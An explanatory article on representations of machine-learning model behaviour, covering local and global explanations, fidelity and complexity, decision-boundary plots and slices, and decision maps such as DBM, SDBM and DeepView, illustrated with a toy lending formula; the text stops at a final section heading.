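# Local and global representations of a model's behaviour: decision-boundary plots, saliency maps and how people read them

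## Models as functions, and what local and global mean

A representation of a model's behaviour is a picture, rule, list or simpler model that shows a person what a trained machine-learning model outputs for some set of inputs. A global representation describes the model across every input that matters for its task, a regional one across part of those inputs, and a local one at a single input and its close surroundings. People need these summaries because a model has an output for every input it could receive, and a person can look at very few of them. A bank checking its lending model, or a doctor deciding whether to rely on a scan classifier, can draw wrong conclusions if a summary covers fewer inputs than it seems to.

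Machine-learning researchers also use the word "representation" for a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output. They study these with tools such as linear probes, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes as tests of what a linear model can decode from a network's intermediate layers. A representation of behaviour, by contrast, is meant for human readers and concerns only the relation between inputs and outputs.

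### Input space, decision zones and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a row of numbers, one for each feature, such as a person's age or the brightness of a pixel. The input space is the set of all inputs the model could receive, with one dimension per feature. The input space is a plane if there are two features, and has 784 dimensions if the inputs are grey images of 28 by 28 pixels.

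The classifier divides this space into decision zones, each made up of all the inputs that receive the same label. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally that the zones never overlap, because the classifier gives each input exactly one label, and that together they fill the whole space. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Princeton University's *Decision Boundaries* points out that a zone can consist of two or more regions that do not touch, so two inputs with the same label may have inputs with a different label between them.

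Consider a lender that scores each applicant by a formula:

score = income × savings − 4 × debt

Each feature runs from 0 to 10, and the lender approves the loan if the score is above 0. The input space is a cube with sides of length 10, and the decision boundary is the curved surface on which income × savings equals 4 × debt. The approval zone fills about 52 per cent of the cube.

Applicant A has income 8, savings 3 and debt 4, written (8, 3, 4). Applicant B is (3, 8, 4). Both score 24 − 16 = 8, and the lender approves both. But because the formula multiplies income by savings, losing a point of savings would affect them differently. A's score would fall to 0 and the lender would refuse A, whereas B's score would fall only to 5 and the lender would still approve B. The lender would refuse B if B's income fell from 3 to 2.

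Anyone can check a summary of the lender against this formula because it fits on one line, unlike the formula for a neural network with millions of weights.

### Why a summary leaves something out

The most direct way to describe a classifier is to run it on every possible input. This is practical with two features. *DeepView* (2019), which presents a method for visualising neural networks, explains that one can apply the classifier at each position in the plane and colour the background by the result. With ten values per feature, this takes 10 × 10 = 100 evaluations. The lender's three features need 1,000 and seven features need ten million, which a computer can still manage, although no reader could go through the table. A 28 by 28 grey image has 784 pixels, so it needs 10⁷⁸⁴ evaluations, which no computer will ever finish. Even that allows only ten shades of grey per pixel, while image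 files commonly use 256.

Any two-dimensional picture of such a model has to leave out most of this. It may show a slice, which varies two features or directions and holds the rest fixed, or it may project the whole space onto two dimensions. According to *DeepView*, an unguided projection can be expected to lose a drastic amount of information.

A complete table would have too many cells to write out, but a short description could still be complete, since a formula can cover 10⁷⁸⁴ inputs in one line. Rao (2025), in the single-author preprint *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives an argument that rules out complete descriptions shorter than the model's shortest program. Rao measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that a summary g has a shorter program than the shortest program for the model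 f. If g agreed with f on every input, g's program would also compute f, which contradicts the assumption that f has no program that short. So g and f must differ on at least one input.

The proof is sound, but the result is limited. It doesn't show how many inputs g gets wrong, and those inputs may never arise in practice. Program length is also a poor measure of readability, since a short program can baffle a person. A model that is already simple needs no simplification, so the lender's formula is itself a complete and exact global representation. Loss becomes unavoidable when the model's shortest description is too long for a person to take in, as is usually the case with neural networks.

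A smooth function with many inputs can still be hard to summarise. Rao considers a function on a unit cube of d dimensions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Dividing each side into m parts and recording one value for each of the mᵈ cells gives an error of at most L√d/(2m). With L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, this method needs 15² = 225 cells in two dimensions and 27⁷, or over ten billion, in seven. Other methods may give a far shorter summary of a particular smooth model. For example, a linear model of 784 pixels takes 785 numbers to describe.

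### Formal definitions of global and local

The clearest recent definitions come from Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026). *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* fits logical rules to the outputs of networks trained on people's preferences among recipes, but its definitions apply to any model f with input space X. They start with a class of simple candidate models and two measures. The error L(T, f, A) measures how poorly a candidate T matches f on a region A of the input space. The complexity Ω(T) counts, for example, the rules in T or its non-zero weights.

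A candidate T is an approximation of f on A if

L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε

where the infimum (the lowest value, or the limit that the values approach) runs over all candidates T′. In words, T comes within a tolerance ε of the best that the class can do. T is an explanation of f on A if, in addition, Ω(T) ≤ κ, where κ is the most complexity that a reader can handle.

Global and local explanations differ only in the choice of A:

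- For a global explanation, A is X_rel, the task-relevant part of the input space, for example the inputs on which people intend to use the model.
- For a local explanation at an input x\*, A is the ball of radius r around it: all inputs x whose distance d(x, x\*) is at most r.

"Global" seldom means every conceivable input, because somebody has to choose X_rel. Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Equi-explanation Maps*, give the example of healthcare providers, who would study patients aged 0 to 120 and would not need a model's output at other ages. Their method splits such a region of interest into parts within which the model follows similar logic. The 2026 definitions already cover these regional summaries, because A can be any non-empty region.

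The radius is also a choice, and it can determine what the explanation contains. Every applicant within 0.8 of A gets a loan, so on that ball the one-word model "approve" has no errors and almost no complexity. It is a perfect local explanation of the label, but A can't learn from it what to watch. At radius 1 the ball includes (8, 2, 4), whom the lender refuses, so the one-word model fails. Distance also depends on units. If the lender recorded income in pounds and savings in thousands, a ball of the same radius would cover different people. Some methods have no sharp cutoff. LIME, a widely used technique that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, samples inputs near x\* and gives each a weight that falls with distance, then looks for the simple model with the lowest sum of weighted error and complexity.

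The definition of approximation has a gap, because it compares T only with other members of the class. If the class contains only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", then "approve everyone" qualifies as a global explanation of the lender because it is the better of the two over the whole cube, even though it is wrong on 48 per cent of it. With a richer class, every candidate that comes close to the best may exceed κ, in which case no explanation exists. A reader therefore needs to know the actual error as well as whether anything in the class does better.

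*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) distinguishes local from global by logic instead of distance. A local statement holds for one input x, and its global counterpart holds for every x. The paper's main example is the sufficient reason, a set of features whose values in x determine the label, whatever values the other features take. For an applicant with income 9 and savings 6, those two features suffice, since 54 exceeds the largest possible penalty for debt, which is 40. For A, all three features are needed, so the only global sufficient reason for the lender is the full set. One counterexample refutes a global claim in this sense, whereas under the 2026 definitions a summary can contain some errors and still be global.

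### Scope, fidelity and complexity

These definitions separate three properties that people conflate in everyday talk of a "good explanation". Scope is the set of inputs a representation describes. Fidelity is how closely the representation matches the model's real outputs within that scope. Complexity is how much a reader has to take in.

Fidelity sounds like a single number, but researchers compute it in several ways. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, approximates the complex model's behaviour. *ExplainReduce* (2025) averages the error over the points of a dataset, so that lower values are better. Yao and colleagues describe a local R² score:

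R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ and gᵢ are the outputs of the model and the surrogate at a sampled input, the weight wᵢ is larger for inputs near the one under study, and f̄ is the weighted mean of the model's outputs. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting f̄. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) compares slopes instead of outputs. This test is stricter in one respect, because two functions can have nearly equal outputs but slope in different directions.

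It also matters whether a score is an average or a worst case. Rao defines both and shows that the average error never exceeds the worst-case one. But the worst-case error can be much larger than the average. For example, a summary can match the lender on 98 per cent of the cube and be wrong about every applicant in one corner.

A plane fitted to the lender's score at applicant A shows how the three properties pull against one another:

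g = 3 × income + 8 × savings − 4 × debt − 24

At A the plane gives exactly the true score, 8. Elsewhere the true score differs from the plane's by (income − 8) × (savings − 3), which is never more than 0.5 within a distance of 1 from A. Farther away the errors can be much larger. For B the plane gives 33, but the true score is 8. For an applicant at (2, 8, 5) it gives 26, a clear approval, but the true score is −4, a refusal. Anyone who keeps the plane must either accept these errors or use it only near A, because correcting them over the whole cube requires putting back the product of income and savings, which adds the complexity the plane was meant to avoid.

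Experiments on neural networks show the same tension. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured the local R² of three kinds of surrogate on five datasets as the underlying network grew. The linear surrogate soon stopped matching the network, and an ordinary decision tree levelled off or declined once the network had two or three layers. A neural decision tree, a more flexible hybrid, kept a high R². *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports that a surrogate that can follow curves reduced error by an average of 32 per cent. Both papers promote the more flexible surrogate, and neither figure measures whether people can still read the surrogate.

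Results from Labbaf and colleagues suggest that a completely faithful explanation can be too long for most people to read, and slow to shorten. Their tool starts from one input, proves that every point in some region containing it receives the same label, and returns the region as a list of inequalities. For a heart-attack classifier with 13 features, one version of the method produced 51 inequalities on average in 0.04 seconds. Exhaustive simplification cut the list to about 4 but took about 17 seconds. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels, the same version needed 209 inequalities, and the attempt to simplify them ran out of time.

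Rao shows that, for a fixed complexity, the best local summary has a worst-case error no higher than that of the best global one, because the global summary can be reused locally. Rao also claims that the complexity of a local summary grows only with the logarithm of the radius. The proof is convincing for balls so small that a single constant suffices. For larger balls, it divides the ball into many parts but omits the complexity added by recording a value for each part, so the claim does not follow.

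A local summary can be harder to compute than a global one, even if it is easier to read. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason of a decision tree takes polynomial time globally but is NP-complete locally, so no efficient general method is known for the local problem. For linear models, the global problem is harder.

### Cases that test the definitions

A feature-importance chart, with one bar per feature, can be local or global, and the two kinds look the same. Suppose the bars show how much one extra point of each feature moves the lender's score. At A the bars for income, savings and debt have lengths 3, 8 and 4. At B they are 8, 3 and 4. Averaged over the cube they are 5, 5 and 4. The charts for A and B are local attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to one output. The averaged chart is global, and although the average is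 correct, it describes neither applicant. Yao and colleagues warn of the same effect when statisticians fit one model to mixed groups of people and get a "phantom population" that matches none of the groups.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of features even for one applicant. Bassan and colleagues define a completion count, the share of all settings of the other features that would leave the label unchanged. It has a local form for one input and a global form over all inputs. Their features are yes-or-no, but the local form can be adapted to the lender's scale. Fixing A's income at 8 preserves approval for 75 per cent of the possible combinations of savings and debt, while fixing A's savings at 3 preserves it for only 37.5 per cent of the combinations of income and debt. This ranks income above savings. The chart of slopes ranked savings higher because it measured the effect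 of a small change in each feature, not how often the feature's present value keeps the loan approved when the others vary.

Counterfactuals describe a change to an input that would alter the label. For example, the lender would have refused A with savings of 2. This statement is exact, but it covers only two points. It doesn't model f on a ball, so it falls outside the 2026 definition of a local explanation, although it is plainly about one input. A nearest counterfactual gives more information. The closest point of the boundary is about 0.87 from A, so a reader can infer that every applicant nearer to A gets a loan. Neither version supports a general conclusion about savings, because the lender refuses applicants with no income whatever their savings.

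A rule can have perfect fidelity and still describe only a small part of a model's behaviour. "If income is above 9 and savings are above 5, the lender approves" is true without exception, since the product exceeds 45 and the penalty for debt is at most 40, but it covers only 5 per cent of the cube. Labbaf and colleagues call this kind of rule a sufficient condition, and they call the set of inputs that satisfy it the rule's impact space. The rule is regional, since it describes neither a ball around one applicant nor the whole task. Readers who take it for the lender's policy will wrongly expect the lender to refuse A, whose income is 8. Any report of a rule's fidelity should therefore also give its coverage, as Yao and colleagues recommend for local surrogates. The 5 per cent here is a share of the cube's volume, and the rule might cover half of the actual applicants or none.

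Whether a summary labelled "global" is accurate also depends on who applies. Suppose every past applicant had income and savings each above 2 and debt of at most 1. The product of income and savings was then always above 4 and the penalty for debt was never more than 4, so the lender approved them all. A summary reading "approves everyone" has perfect fidelity on these records, whether one takes the average, as *ExplainReduce* does, or the worst case. On the full cube it is right 52 per cent of the time. It counts as global if X_rel means people like the past applicants, but it is wrong about an applicant with income 3, savings 3 and debt 5.

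## Decision-boundary plots from two features and from slices

A classifier with two features is simple enough for one picture to show its label for every input. Drawing the picture takes five steps:

1. Choose a rectangle that covers the data, with one feature on each axis.
2. Lay a grid of points over the rectangle.
3. Run the model at every grid point.
4. Colour each point by its label, more strongly where the model is more confident.
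5. Plot the data on top, coloured by their true labels.

The decision boundary runs wherever the background changes colour, and the model gets a data point wrong if the point's colour doesn't match its background. scikit-learn's *DecisionBoundaryDisplay*, a common Python tool for these plots, evaluates the model at 10,000 points by default, on a 100 by 100 grid. The plotted rectangle extends 1 unit beyond the data on every side by default. That is a small margin for ages in years, but an axis for a feature between 0 and 1 will run from −1 to 2, and two-thirds of it will lie outside the range of the data.

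This plot is fully global because the model has no features beyond the two plotted, so every input has its own point in the plane. The plot can still miss a region narrower than the grid spacing, and it leaves out anything beyond the edge of the rectangle, but using a finer grid or a larger rectangle addresses these limits.

However, the plot is global only for the model it shows. The scikit-learn tool accepts exactly two features, so its example with the iris dataset, which has four measurements for each flower, trains a classifier on the first two alone. The plot describes that classifier completely, but not one trained on all four measurements. *Classifier comparison*, a scikit-learn gallery of such plots on synthetic data, warns that the intuition they give may not carry over to real datasets, partly because a flat boundary can more easily separate data with many features.

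### Adding a third feature

The lender from the previous section approves a loan when income × savings is greater than 4 × debt. Drawing this rule on a page requires fixing one feature, such as debt. At debt 4, the boundary is the curve income × savings = 16, and the lender approves 55 per cent of the square. Applicant A, with income 8 and savings 3, has a product of 24 and gets the loan. At debt 10, the boundary is income × savings = 40, and the lender approves only 23 per cent of the square and refuses A. The decision on A changes at debt 6, where 4 × debt reaches 24. Both plots are correct, but a reader who has only one of them can't tell that debt matters.

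The shape of the boundary also depends on which feature is fixed. With income fixed at 8, the boundary is the straight line debt = 2 × savings, and the lender seems to follow a linear rule. With income fixed at 3, the line is debt = 0.75 × savings. A reader has to compare the two slopes to discover that the lender multiplies income by savings.

Each of these plots is a slice that holds one feature at a single value, so a boundary plot can be a local representation even though it looks like a map of the whole model. For the lender, a reader could look through eleven slices, one for each whole number of debt from 0 to 10. A model with seven features and ten values for each has 100,000 slices for each of its 21 pairs of features.

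Software can help to choose among them. Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, describe a program in which the user fixes all but one or two features and changes the fixed values by clicking on plots of the data. The program also draws the data points that lie near the current slice. Each point gets a similarity score

s = max(0, 1 − d/σ)

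where d is its distance from the slice, measured in the fixed features, and σ is a cutoff. Points fade as s falls and vanish at 0. This matters because, as O'Connell and Hurley (2016), in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, point out, a slice typically has no observed data lying on it, and readers then can't see how far the data support the model there. In an example with air-quality data, Hurley and colleagues fixed solar radiation at 250 and found a single observation near a wind speed of 20, so the model's ozone prediction there may be unreliable. When they lowered solar radiation to 150 and then to 50, ozone depended less and less on wind. As with the lender, no single slice could have revealed this.

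They also counted the observations near each slice, using datasets with 2,000 rows and 15 numerical features. Slices through randomly chosen observations had an average of 16 observations nearby in data on house sales and 8 in data on decathlon results. In artificial data spread evenly over the space, the average was 1.1, including the chosen observation itself. Slices through the centres of clusters averaged 34 and 23 for the two real datasets, but a tour of 30 such slices came near just over a quarter of the observations. Other tours show slices at the inputs where a model's errors are largest or where two models disagree most. Hurley and colleagues consider these methods useful for up to 30 features, far fewer than the number of pixels in an image.

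### Slices through images

Researchers move an image along two directions, each of which changes many pixels at once, because varying only two pixels would rarely change the model's predicted label. If x is the image and a and b are the directions, the point (u, v) on the plot represents the image x + ua + vb.

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) used the plane through three images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes. The first axis is x₂ − x₁. The second is x₃ − x₁ with the part that runs along the first axis removed, so that the axes are at right angles. They ran each network at 2,500 points on the plane, reaching slightly beyond the three images. Only three points on such a plot are real pictures. The centre of the triangle they form is an equal blend of all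 three.

Somepalli and colleagues plotted planes through three real images because planes through random noise turned out to be almost a single colour. One of their networks labelled all the noise "bird". Noise fills nearly all of the input space by volume, so the single-colour plots are more typical, and the three-image plane is informative only because people care about inputs that resemble photographs. They also prove that any function that changes slowly enough everywhere must stay close to its median over most of a high-dimensional space. Trained networks can change quickly near real images, which may break that condition, so the noise plots are better evidence than the proof.

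Some of the detail in a single plane depends on chance in training. Separate training runs of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, agreed on about 84 per cent of the points across 500 planes. Two islands of the same colour may also be parts of one region that connect outside the plane, just as a straight cut across both arms of a horseshoe leaves two separate faces.

Other slices start from one image. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), which compares defences against attacks on image classifiers, uses two perpendicular directions. The first is the direction in which the network's error rises fastest, averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the image. The plot consists of 41 × 41 = 1,681 predictions. Pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1 are set to the nearest limit.

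### How near the boundary stays

A tiny alteration to an image, in the right direction, can change the label a network gives it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) investigated how many such directions surround an ordinary image. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, which the networks classified correctly. They compared two versions each of ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, one trained only on unaltered images (natural training) and one also trained on images altered to fool the network (adversarial training).

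For each image, an optimiser searched for the smallest change that would alter the label while keeping every pixel in the valid range. It then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. Because the optimiser can miss the smallest change, the distances it found are upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary. To examine the boundary between these directions, the researchers also sampled 100 random directions within the 50-dimensional subspace they define around the image and searched for the boundary along each.

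Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes over an image's 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A distance of 0.25, spread evenly, changes each value by little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The accuracy figures that Paiton and colleagues report for the two ResNet-50s imply the following counts of images, out of 100, whose label changes within a given distance:

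| Distance | Natural training, 1st direction | Natural training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With natural training, the boundary was almost as close in the tenth direction as in the first, and the distance kept growing slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth. Adversarial training pushed the boundary several times farther away. According to the paper's abstract, distances "reduce" after adversarial training, but the paper's measurements show the opposite. The changes became visible at around the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the naturally trained one. WideResNet-70 gave similar results, and the type of training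 mattered much more than the network's design.

One direction can't reveal this pattern because it gives only a single distance. A short distance could mean that a thin spike of another zone extends towards the image, or that a broad stretch of the boundary lies close to it. A plot along two directions shows the boundary's outline in one plane and leaves the other 3,070 dimensions unseen. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary usually stayed close to the image between the axes as well. They argue that this counts against earlier suggestions that the inputs that fool a network lie in isolated pockets or behind sharp protrusions of the boundary.

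A perfectly flat boundary would be close to the image in only one of the 50 directions, because a path at right angles to the shortest route runs parallel to the boundary. So the boundary must bend around the image, or the boundaries of several zones must pass close by. The optimiser may also have missed the exact shortest route, in which case later directions could include part of it.

The evidence for a broad, nearby boundary is good but incomplete. The researchers left out boundary points with pixel values outside the valid range, which removed up to 60 per cent of the random directions for the naturally trained network and up to 40 per cent for the other network. Distant points are more likely to fall outside the range, so the remaining distances are probably shorter and more even than the full set would be. The pattern was also weaker on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where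 the optimiser found fewer than 30 directions for over 95 per cent of the images. In six-dimensional subspaces of the naturally trained MNIST network, about 90 per cent of the random directions met the boundary only outside the valid range.

Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature, on 50 of the CIFAR-10 images with 10 directions each. Curvature is zero for a flat surface and 1/r for a sphere of radius r. When they tested their formula on spheres, it gave the correct curvature, whereas two formulas from earlier work were often far off. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, while with natural training it tended to bow away from the image. The boundary was also flatter between two test images than between an image and its altered version, so a plane through several real images can make a network's boundary look flatter than it is along the shortest routes to a different label.

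Adversarial training also changed which labels lay nearby. The mix of neighbouring labels became more varied for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 and for six in WideResNet-70. A plot along two directions may miss most of these neighbours.

### Exact distances in a slice

Paiton and colleagues prefer slices to projections. A projection can put different inputs on the same point, distorts the distances between them, and doesn't let the reader recover the exact input from a point on the page. Each point on a slice is one known input, and if the axes are at right angles and share a scale, a centimetre on the page represents the same distance everywhere.

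This holds only if the slice is flat. Clipping pixel values to the valid range, as in the retina paper, bends it. Paiton and colleagues tested, on 100 digit images, two earlier methods that also clip values, and found that no pair of supposedly perpendicular directions was still exactly perpendicular. Clipping also makes the actual change smaller, so the plot can overstate how far an altered image is from the original.

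Even in a flat slice, the nearest visible boundary may not be the nearest boundary overall. For applicant A, the boundary is 0.97 away in the slice with debt fixed, 0.89 with income fixed and 1.6 with savings fixed. The true shortest distance is 0.87, along a route that changes all three features. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, if the boundary is flat, a randomly chosen plane through an image will typically show it 40 to 50 times as far away as it is. Paiton and colleagues choose the directions by optimisation, which largely solves this problem for the nearest boundary, but the resulting plot shows the worst case. Several of their published cross-sections are even more selective, since they show the subspaces in which the boundary reached unusually far out between the axes.

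Slices are therefore better for measuring how far one image is from a change of label. They are poor at showing how a model treats a whole dataset, because each contains only one or a few real images. Decision maps such as those of *DeepView* put hundreds of images on one page, but with distortions that slices avoid. Even an exact pixel distance can be a poor guide to what people see. In one example from Paiton and colleagues, a ship altered by a distance of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

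## Decision maps of high-dimensional classifiers

A decision map shows a whole dataset as dots on a coloured background. It looks like the two-feature plots described earlier, but the classifier may use hundreds of features.

### From dataset to map

Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the procedure that the main methods share. It starts with a trained classifier and a dataset, usually the training data:

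1. Project the dataset onto a plane, so that each input becomes a dot.
2. Train an inverse projection, which takes the two coordinates of a dot and returns an input as close as possible to the original.
3. Lay a grid of pixels over the dots.
4. Turn each pixel into an input with the inverse projection.
5. Run the classifier on each of these inputs and colour the pixel by the label.

If P is the projection, P⁻¹ the inverse projection and f the classifier, pixel p gets the colour of the label f(P⁻¹(p)).

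t-SNE and UMAP are common choices for the projection. Both try to place inputs near each other on the page if they are close in input space. Neither preserves distances reliably, and the axes have no units, so the maps are hard to read. Wang partly makes up for this by adding a map for each feature, in which a pixel's colour shows that feature's value in the pixel's input. For a model that classifies the mineral pyrite by the type of deposit it came from, these maps showed that nickel above 1,000 parts per million distinguishes one type from the rest.

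An inverse projection can't fully undo a projection, because different inputs can be projected to the same point. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, give the example of a sphere flattened onto a plane, where points from opposite sides coincide. Between the projected samples, there is no original input to recover, so the inverse projection's output is a guess. Most of a map consists of such guesses. Wang and Telea used maps of 250,000 pixels (500 × 500) for datasets of 5,000 samples, so at least 98 per cent of the pixels contained no sample.

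A pixel's colour is always correct for the pixel's own input, because it comes from running the classifier on that input. But a reader may wrongly assume that a real input plotted on the pixel must get the same label.

### DBM, SDBM and DeepView

The three best-known methods obtain the projection and its inverse in different ways. With DBM (decision boundary maps), the user can choose any projection, often UMAP or t-SNE, and a neural network learns the inverse. Neither step uses labels or the classifier, so retraining the classifier on the same data can change the colours without moving the dots.

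SDBM (supervised decision boundary maps) uses an autoencoder to learn both mappings together. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input, here to two numbers, and then reconstructs it. The network also learns to predict class labels, either the true ones or ones from a clustering algorithm. The user can no longer choose the projection.

DeepView uses UMAP both to project inputs onto a plane and to map points on the plane back to inputs, but it computes the distance between two inputs from both their features and the classifier's outputs for them. Inputs that the classifier treats alike therefore end up closer together, and the layout can change whenever the classifier does.

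Maps of the same classifier can look very different depending on the method used to draw them. In Wang's comparison on four real datasets, SDBM's zones looked like the arms of a star, DeepView's looked like separate blobs, and DBM's varied more in shape. The shape of a zone is therefore weak evidence about the classifier's geometry.

None of the three methods was best in every test. DBM scored highest on handwritten digits but failed on news reports with 5,000 features, where DeepView did best. SDBM took less than 10 seconds to train on average. DeepView took over 2.7 hours on 5,000 samples with 500 features when the classifier was a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, recommend DBM for users who already have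 a projection in mind. They advise against DeepView if the dataset is large and speed matters, or if the user needs a smooth map.

### Map accuracy

Map accuracy is the share of data samples that land on a pixel of the right label:

map accuracy = (number of samples x for which f(P⁻¹(P(x))) is the true label of x) / (number of samples)

In effect, each sample makes a round trip to the page and back, and the classifier labels the input that returns.

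This score reflects the quality of both the map and the classifier. If a classifier mislabels 20 per cent of the samples, a perfect map of it has a map accuracy of 80 per cent. A flawed map can score higher than its classifier. In Wang's pyrite study, a logistic regression model labelled 85.5 per cent of the samples correctly, but its SDBM map placed 91.8 per cent of them on the colour of their true class.

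To separate the two, Wang also computes data consistency, the share of samples for which f(P⁻¹(P(x))) = f(x). This measures fidelity because it compares the map with the classifier, not with the true labels. It was 87.1 per cent for the logistic regression model, so the map differed from the classifier on about one sample in eight. In roughly half or more of these cases, the map was right and the classifier was wrong.

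A map's high consistency with its classifier may not carry over to new kinds of data. Wang chose an SVM for the pyrite task, and the map agreed with the SVM on 90 per cent of the test samples. Wang then applied both to pyrite from Zaozigou, a Chinese gold deposit that had supplied none of the training data. The SVM classified none of the 41 samples from sedimentary rock as sedimentary pyrite, while the map placed 19 of them in the sedimentary zone. The map's placements may make geological sense, and Wang found it useful that the samples formed two clusters on the map, one of which may have been in contact with ore fluids. But the map misrepresented the SVM's classification of at least 46 per cent of these samples.

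Neither map accuracy nor data consistency covers pixels without samples. To test those, Wang turned each pixel into an input, projected that input back onto the map, and repeated this up to ten times to see how long the label lasted. On artificial data with five easily separated clusters, all three methods had perfect scores on the test samples. But the average stability of the pixels, where 1 means every label lasted all ten rounds, was 0.80 for SDBM and 0.99 for the other two.

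On real data, DBM produced islands of colour that contained no samples, and many of these had unstable labels. In a dataset of smartphone motion readings, one such island consisted of inputs far from all the training data. An island without samples may therefore be an artefact of the inverse projection. Distances on the map are also unreliable. Some pixels at the centre of DBM zones had no boundary nearby on the map, but their inputs were very close to the real decision boundary.

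### Why a map covers only a surface

Every input on a decision map comes from two coordinates. If the inverse projection is smooth, a small step (δ₁, δ₂) on the map changes the input by about δ₁a + δ₂b, where the vectors a and b are the input's rates of change along each coordinate. The inputs on the map therefore form a surface, however many features the classifier has. For images with 784 pixels, the real decision boundary generally has 783 dimensions, and the line on the map shows only where that boundary meets the surface.

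The lender from the first section, which approves a loan when income × savings exceeds 4 × debt, shows what this means for a reader. If past applicants' debts were usually about the average of their income and savings, a simple projection could plot only income and savings, and the inverse projection would fill in debt as that average. The boundary on the map would be the curve income × savings = 2 × (income + savings), with 49 per cent of the square coloured "approve". An applicant with income 8, savings 3 and debt 7 would land on a pixel calculated with a debt of 5.5. With that debt the score is 24 − 22 = 2, so the pixel is coloured "approve", but the applicant's actual score is 24 − 28 = −4 and the lender refuses the loan. If past applicants had borrowed half as much, the approval zone would fill 76 per cent of the map under the same lending rule.

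Wang and Telea tested the effect on real data with three features, so that they could draw the whole input space. They used three of the four measurements in the iris dataset for two of its species, 100 flowers in all, and trained six classifiers: logistic regression, an SVM, a neural network, a decision tree, a random forest (which combines many trees) and k-nearest neighbours (which copies the majority label of the closest training samples). They ran each classifier on a grid of 150³ (3,375,000) points to find its true decision zones, and then drew the surface of each map in the same 3D space.

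Each surface passed through the data and cut the true boundary roughly at right angles. DBM and SDBM produced smooth surfaces that missed many samples, while DeepView's surface was rougher and passed from sample to sample. DBM and SDBM are therefore better for seeing how a classifier extrapolates, and DeepView for seeing what it does close to its training data. None of the three methods is designed to keep its surface near the decision boundary, the region Wang and Telea consider most interesting.

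One of the decision tree's two zones consisted of two separate blocks, one above the other. Only the DBM map showed both. The SDBM and DeepView surfaces each missed one, so a reader of either map would have concluded that the zone was in one piece.

Wang's thesis repeats the test with three more inverse projections. For most of the methods, including DBM, it uses multidimensional scaling (MDS), a projection that aims to preserve the distances between samples. None of the six maps showed the split, including DBM's. DBM's earlier success therefore probably depended on the projection and would be hard to predict when nobody can see the true zones.

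Maps can also show splits that don't exist. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but DeepView and iLAMP, one of the added methods, drew it with complicated lines and disconnected zones. Wang and Telea had concluded that maps capture a boundary's general character quite well, such as whether it is smooth or rugged, but the later results support this only for some methods. iLAMP's surface broke into a jumble of triangles that reached more of the input space than any other method's surface, but its boundaries jumped about. Wang considers both DeepView and iLAMP unsuitable for decision maps for this reason, and prefers smooth methods such as DBM and SDBM.

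With more than three features nobody can draw the surface, so Wang and Telea estimated its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points spreads out. For each point they took the 120 nearest neighbours and counted the fewest perpendicular directions that account for more than 95 per cent of the variation. The table compares the original samples with the same samples after a round trip through the projection and its inverse:

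| Dataset | Features | Original samples | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 10 | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| Artificial clusters | 30 | 26.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Artificial clusters | 100 | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Smartphone motion | 561 | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

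For the pixels themselves, the estimated dimension was exactly 2 almost everywhere with DBM and SDBM. With DeepView it averaged 2.20 and rose as high as 9 near some samples. When Wang and Telea enlarged two such areas and used a finer grid, the estimate there also fell to about 2. DeepView's higher estimates therefore come from a crumpled surface, which seems to fill more dimensions when the measuring points are far apart.

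The estimates for the original samples are rough. The clusters with 100 features should have scored 100, and earlier studies put the digits between 13 and 33. But no plausible correction would bring the estimates down to 2. As Wang and Telea point out, the result was not inevitable. An infinitely folded curve can pass through every point of a square, so two coordinates could in principle reach every part of a larger space. The measurements show that existing methods do not come close to this.

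### Projecting Shapley values instead of data
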